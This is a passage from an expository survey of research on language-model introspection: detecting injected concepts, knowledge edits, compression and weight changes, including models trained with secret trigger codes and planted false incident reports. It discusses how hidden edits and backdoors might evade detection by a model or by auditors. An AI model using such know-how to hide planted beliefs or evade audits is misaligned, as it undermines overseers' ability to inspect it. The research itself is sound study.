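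The researchers also applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers to see what it would have answered at each stage. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end, then fell sharply in the last two or three. A low rate of reports therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

The document doesn't help every model. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Asking the Qwen model a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68% to 84%, depending on what else was in the prompt. But the model could answer that question because the concept was influencing it, without detecting that anybody had intervened.

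Training models to refuse requests may partly explain why they often fail to report changes to their internal workings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the internal direction linked to refusal from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. For prefills, Nguyen and colleagues found that removing refusal instead almost eliminated their models' ability to recognise altered replies. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. In Lindsey's experiments, they also worked best at different layers.

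### Training models to detect injections

Training can make models much more reliable at detecting injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train seven open models on injections of 500 concepts. The training examples also included random vectors, untouched activations, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. The table gives percentages for four of the models on 121 concepts left out of training.

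| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm when the researchers had left the activations alone. But the models had learned to recognise a particular family of vectors. When the researchers calculated the concept vectors in other ways, Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, and at most 9% of the rest.

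Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers injected vectors that pushed models towards a wrong answer to a factual question, Qwen 2.5 32B gave the wrong answer 21.2% of the time before training and 34.8% afterwards. The training also harmed other abilities. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the trained changes by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection.

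### A general push towards "yes"

A large disturbance might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked for this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran the same check on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and got the opposite result. At the strongest setting, an injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two effects were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

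In that model, then, a "yes" was no evidence of detection. But it did well on questions where a bias towards "yes" couldn't help. When the researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. These are the best results from many settings, and the ability disappeared when the injection was made in a later layer.

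*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives another argument against the simple explanation that one direction in the activations produces "yes". If it did, moving the opposite way should make "yes" less likely. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the result in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions made the model report an injection.

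*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to avoid the problem. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and the model had to choose one of the ten labels or "none". The software scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own writing as a clue. The table gives average percentages over six kinds of label.

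| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. The results probably overstate the models' general ability, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. The results also depended heavily on the labels. With digits in shuffled order as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the clean trials.

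They also found that a small group of attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) in the middle layers affected whether the model reported an injection at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped it choose the position. When the researchers reset the middle-layer heads to their normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still had information about the position.

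*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trains small models on a similar ten-sentence task. It reports that the ability appears only in larger models and is absent at 1 billion parameters without such training.

### Detecting something without knowing what

A model may detect that something has happened and then guess what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported up to 53.9% of injections and Llama up to 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama only 50. The models named the right concept much less often, in at most about 14% of cases.

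"Apple" made up 74.8% of the specific wrong concepts Qwen named, and it was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but the guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things.

Three further experiments distinguished detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept. Adding the concept's name to the model's earlier reply improved identification more than detection. Stopping the injection before the model began its answer hardly changed detection, but made the model much less likely to mention the right concept when the injection was in a middle or late layer. Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones. In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared around 12 words into the answer, and correct ones after an average of 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The continuing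 injection probably steered the model towards the right word as it wrote.

Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is real, but their controls show how fragile it is. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that a thought had been injected into a different model as into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so the push towards "yes" explains only part of the effect at that setting.

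This pattern would limit what an investigator could learn from the agent. If the agent detected something odd when asked about the table, it might confidently invent an account of what the developers had changed.

### Altered activations or an odd prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model could succeed just by detecting that something was unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations untouched but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

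They first gave the models only two options, an injected thought or no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected many real injections and rarely gave false alarms on ordinary prompts, as Claude had done. But they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. The researchers then added a third option for a manipulated prompt. Llama performed close to chance and chose the injection option too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B's results also largely matched Lindsey's with two options, but it failed with three.

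Singh and colleagues argue that accurate reports are not enough to establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent facts about its own internal states. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could give accurate reports without representing such facts. They think researchers would also need evidence about how the model produces the report. They don't conclude that the models are incapable of introspection.

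Under Zou and colleagues' less demanding definition, detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change and doesn't come from reading the text. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call introspection. Supporters can still claim that some models report changes that leave no trace in their text, and that a push towards answering "yes" can't explain how models find the right position. Critics can still object that nobody has shown that untrained models reliably know what was injected, or know that an injection rather than a strange prompt caused the anomaly.

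Even a crude anomaly detector would be useful for finding hidden corrections if it responded only to edits. But an agent that confuses odd input with altered activations might raise a false alarm whenever it read a strange customer email. It might do the same with records from the night a table disappeared, many of which would be unusual but genuine.

### Why a weight edit is different

An injection changes a model's activations but not its weights, so the later layers can still respond to activations that don't fit the text. A weight edit changes the same network that would have to detect the edit. An edited model, like a retrained one, also has no earlier activations to compare with its current ones.

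How much this matters depends on the edit. A ROME edit changes one matrix and leaves every later layer unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, it adds (−1, 1) to the layer's output whenever the text names the deleted table. The later layers then receive much the same input as if (−1, 1) had been injected at that point, so a model that can detect injections might in principle detect the edit too.

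A ROME edit is probably harder for a model to detect than an injected concept, because ROME optimizes its vector so that the later layers produce the new answer and still describe the subject normally, whereas nobody adjusts an injected concept to suit the text. ROME also acts at a single token, while Lindsey injected the concept at every token from the question onwards. Training a model to detect injections might not help, since the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained missed vectors unlike those they had learned from.

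Synthetic document fine-tuning may leave even less to detect, because it can change many layers together, including those that might have responded to an anomaly. In *Believe It or Not*, a linear probe did not detect the most plausible false facts, so a model that relied on a similar internal signal would miss them too.

A model that correctly detects a change might still misidentify what kind it was. In some of their tests, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights when they had altered only its activations. The model detected these changes about as well as it did when the description was accurate. An agent's claim that somebody had edited its weights would therefore be weak evidence that the weights, rather than the activations, had been changed.

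### Models that guess whether they have been compressed

Compression is a more direct test because it changes a model's weights permanently. Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but slightly alters the model's computations.

The two studies of whether models notice their own compression seem to disagree. Poon and Xu (2025), in *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*, asked several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, about their compression. They report that many could identify it accurately, especially when the prompt contained reference examples. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), named after the medical term for being unaware of one's own disability, found no spontaneous awareness of compression. Its researchers could train models to report it, but the trained models failed when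 quantised by a different method.

The reference examples may explain much of the difference. *Anosognosia in LLMs* also found that models could recognise the effects of compression by comparing several samples of text, but not from a single text. A model with examples in its prompt may be able to compare its writing with them instead of sensing anything about its weights. The agent in the deleted-table case has no examples of how it would have answered before the edit, unless some of its old transcripts still exist.

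Compression affects every answer a model gives, so its effects have many chances to appear. An edit to one fact may show up only when somebody asks about that fact.

### A model that repairs a damaged copy

A model with access to weights can look for damage directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B a damaged copy of itself. They replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with random numbers about 200 times as large as the usual values, after which the copy could no longer solve any of 200 mathematics problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model could run code on the copy's weights, read the copy's activations and test changes, but it couldn't train the copy or read the original weights.

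The model found the damaged matrix and wrote new values into it. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems and recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks that the model hadn't used for testing. The 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions failed to repair their own copies, and the 2-billion-parameter version made no edits.

This doesn't show that a model can notice its own damage, because the undamaged model did the examining. It was more like an outside auditor, who can test a suspect system without relying on that system's judgement. The damage was also far more obvious than a knowledge edit, which leaves the model fluent and changes one answer to something plausible. Still, an agent with similar tools might be able to run some of the weight-based checks that auditors use. Most companies don't give agents access to their own weights, and developers hiding a correction would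 have good reason not to.

### Describing behaviour learned in training

Models can sometimes describe what training has done to them. According to Lindsey's summary, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about their attitude to risk. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give particular weights to different factors when making decisions, and it could then report those weights without seeing its own choices.

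*Looking Inward* (2024) describes a related ability. Researchers trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, and these predictions changed when the researchers changed the models' behaviour.

These models reported how they now behave, which is different from noticing a change. A model that describes itself as risk-seeking may have no information about whether it was more cautious last week. Similarly, an agent with edited weights could accurately predict that it would blame the disk if asked about the table. The edit would make that prediction correct, but an investigator could not tell from it that the agent had once answered differently.

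### Training a model to describe its weight changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about changes in their weights. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then used 4,660 of these versions to train a separate LoRA add-on, which was meant to make any version it was attached to name its hidden topic. They tested it on the remaining 100.

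When the researchers asked the Qwen3 4B versions what topic they had learned, without the secret code, the answers averaged 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. With the add-on, the average was 4.76. The models' weights contained the information, but it almost never appeared in their answers without the add-on.

A second experiment is closer to the disk story. Each version learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the add-on had to produce a headline that the stories never stated. The specially trained add-on averaged a score of 4.22, compared with 1.00, the lowest possible score, when the researchers simply asked the model.

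An auditor with the agent's original model could similarly plant thousands of invented incidents in separate copies of it, train an add-on to describe them, and attach the add-on to the suspect agent. The add-on might then report that the agent had learned about a disk failure. That would reveal the subject of the training, but not whether the information was false.

The method also generalizes poorly. The add-on trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on the news stories, and the one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. An auditor would therefore need to guess what kind of change the developers had made before preparing the training examples. When Goel and colleagues trained an add-on to report the secret codes themselves, it found none in 100 attempts. Each test model had only one planted change, but a real update could combine a false incident report with months of ordinary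 training.

The add-on is better understood as an auditor's tool than as a sense the agent already has, because attaching it changes the model again and the answer comes from the model and the add-on together.

### The missing test of a single edited fact

No published study appears to test whether a model can notice a single edited fact, either unprompted or when asked. Researchers could test this by editing a different fact in each of many copies of a model, then asking every copy which of several facts was changed. As in the experiments with ten sentences, a general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't help a copy answer correctly. Unedited copies, with "none" as an option, would provide the false positive rate.

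A third group of copies should receive true facts the model hadn't learned, written into the weights with the same method. If the model flagged true and false additions equally often, it would probably be detecting signs of editing, such as the unusual confidence that ROME edits produce. If it flagged only the false ones, it would more likely be detecting a conflict with other things it had learned. A model that could detect only such conflicts could miss the disk story if its weights held nothing else about the table.
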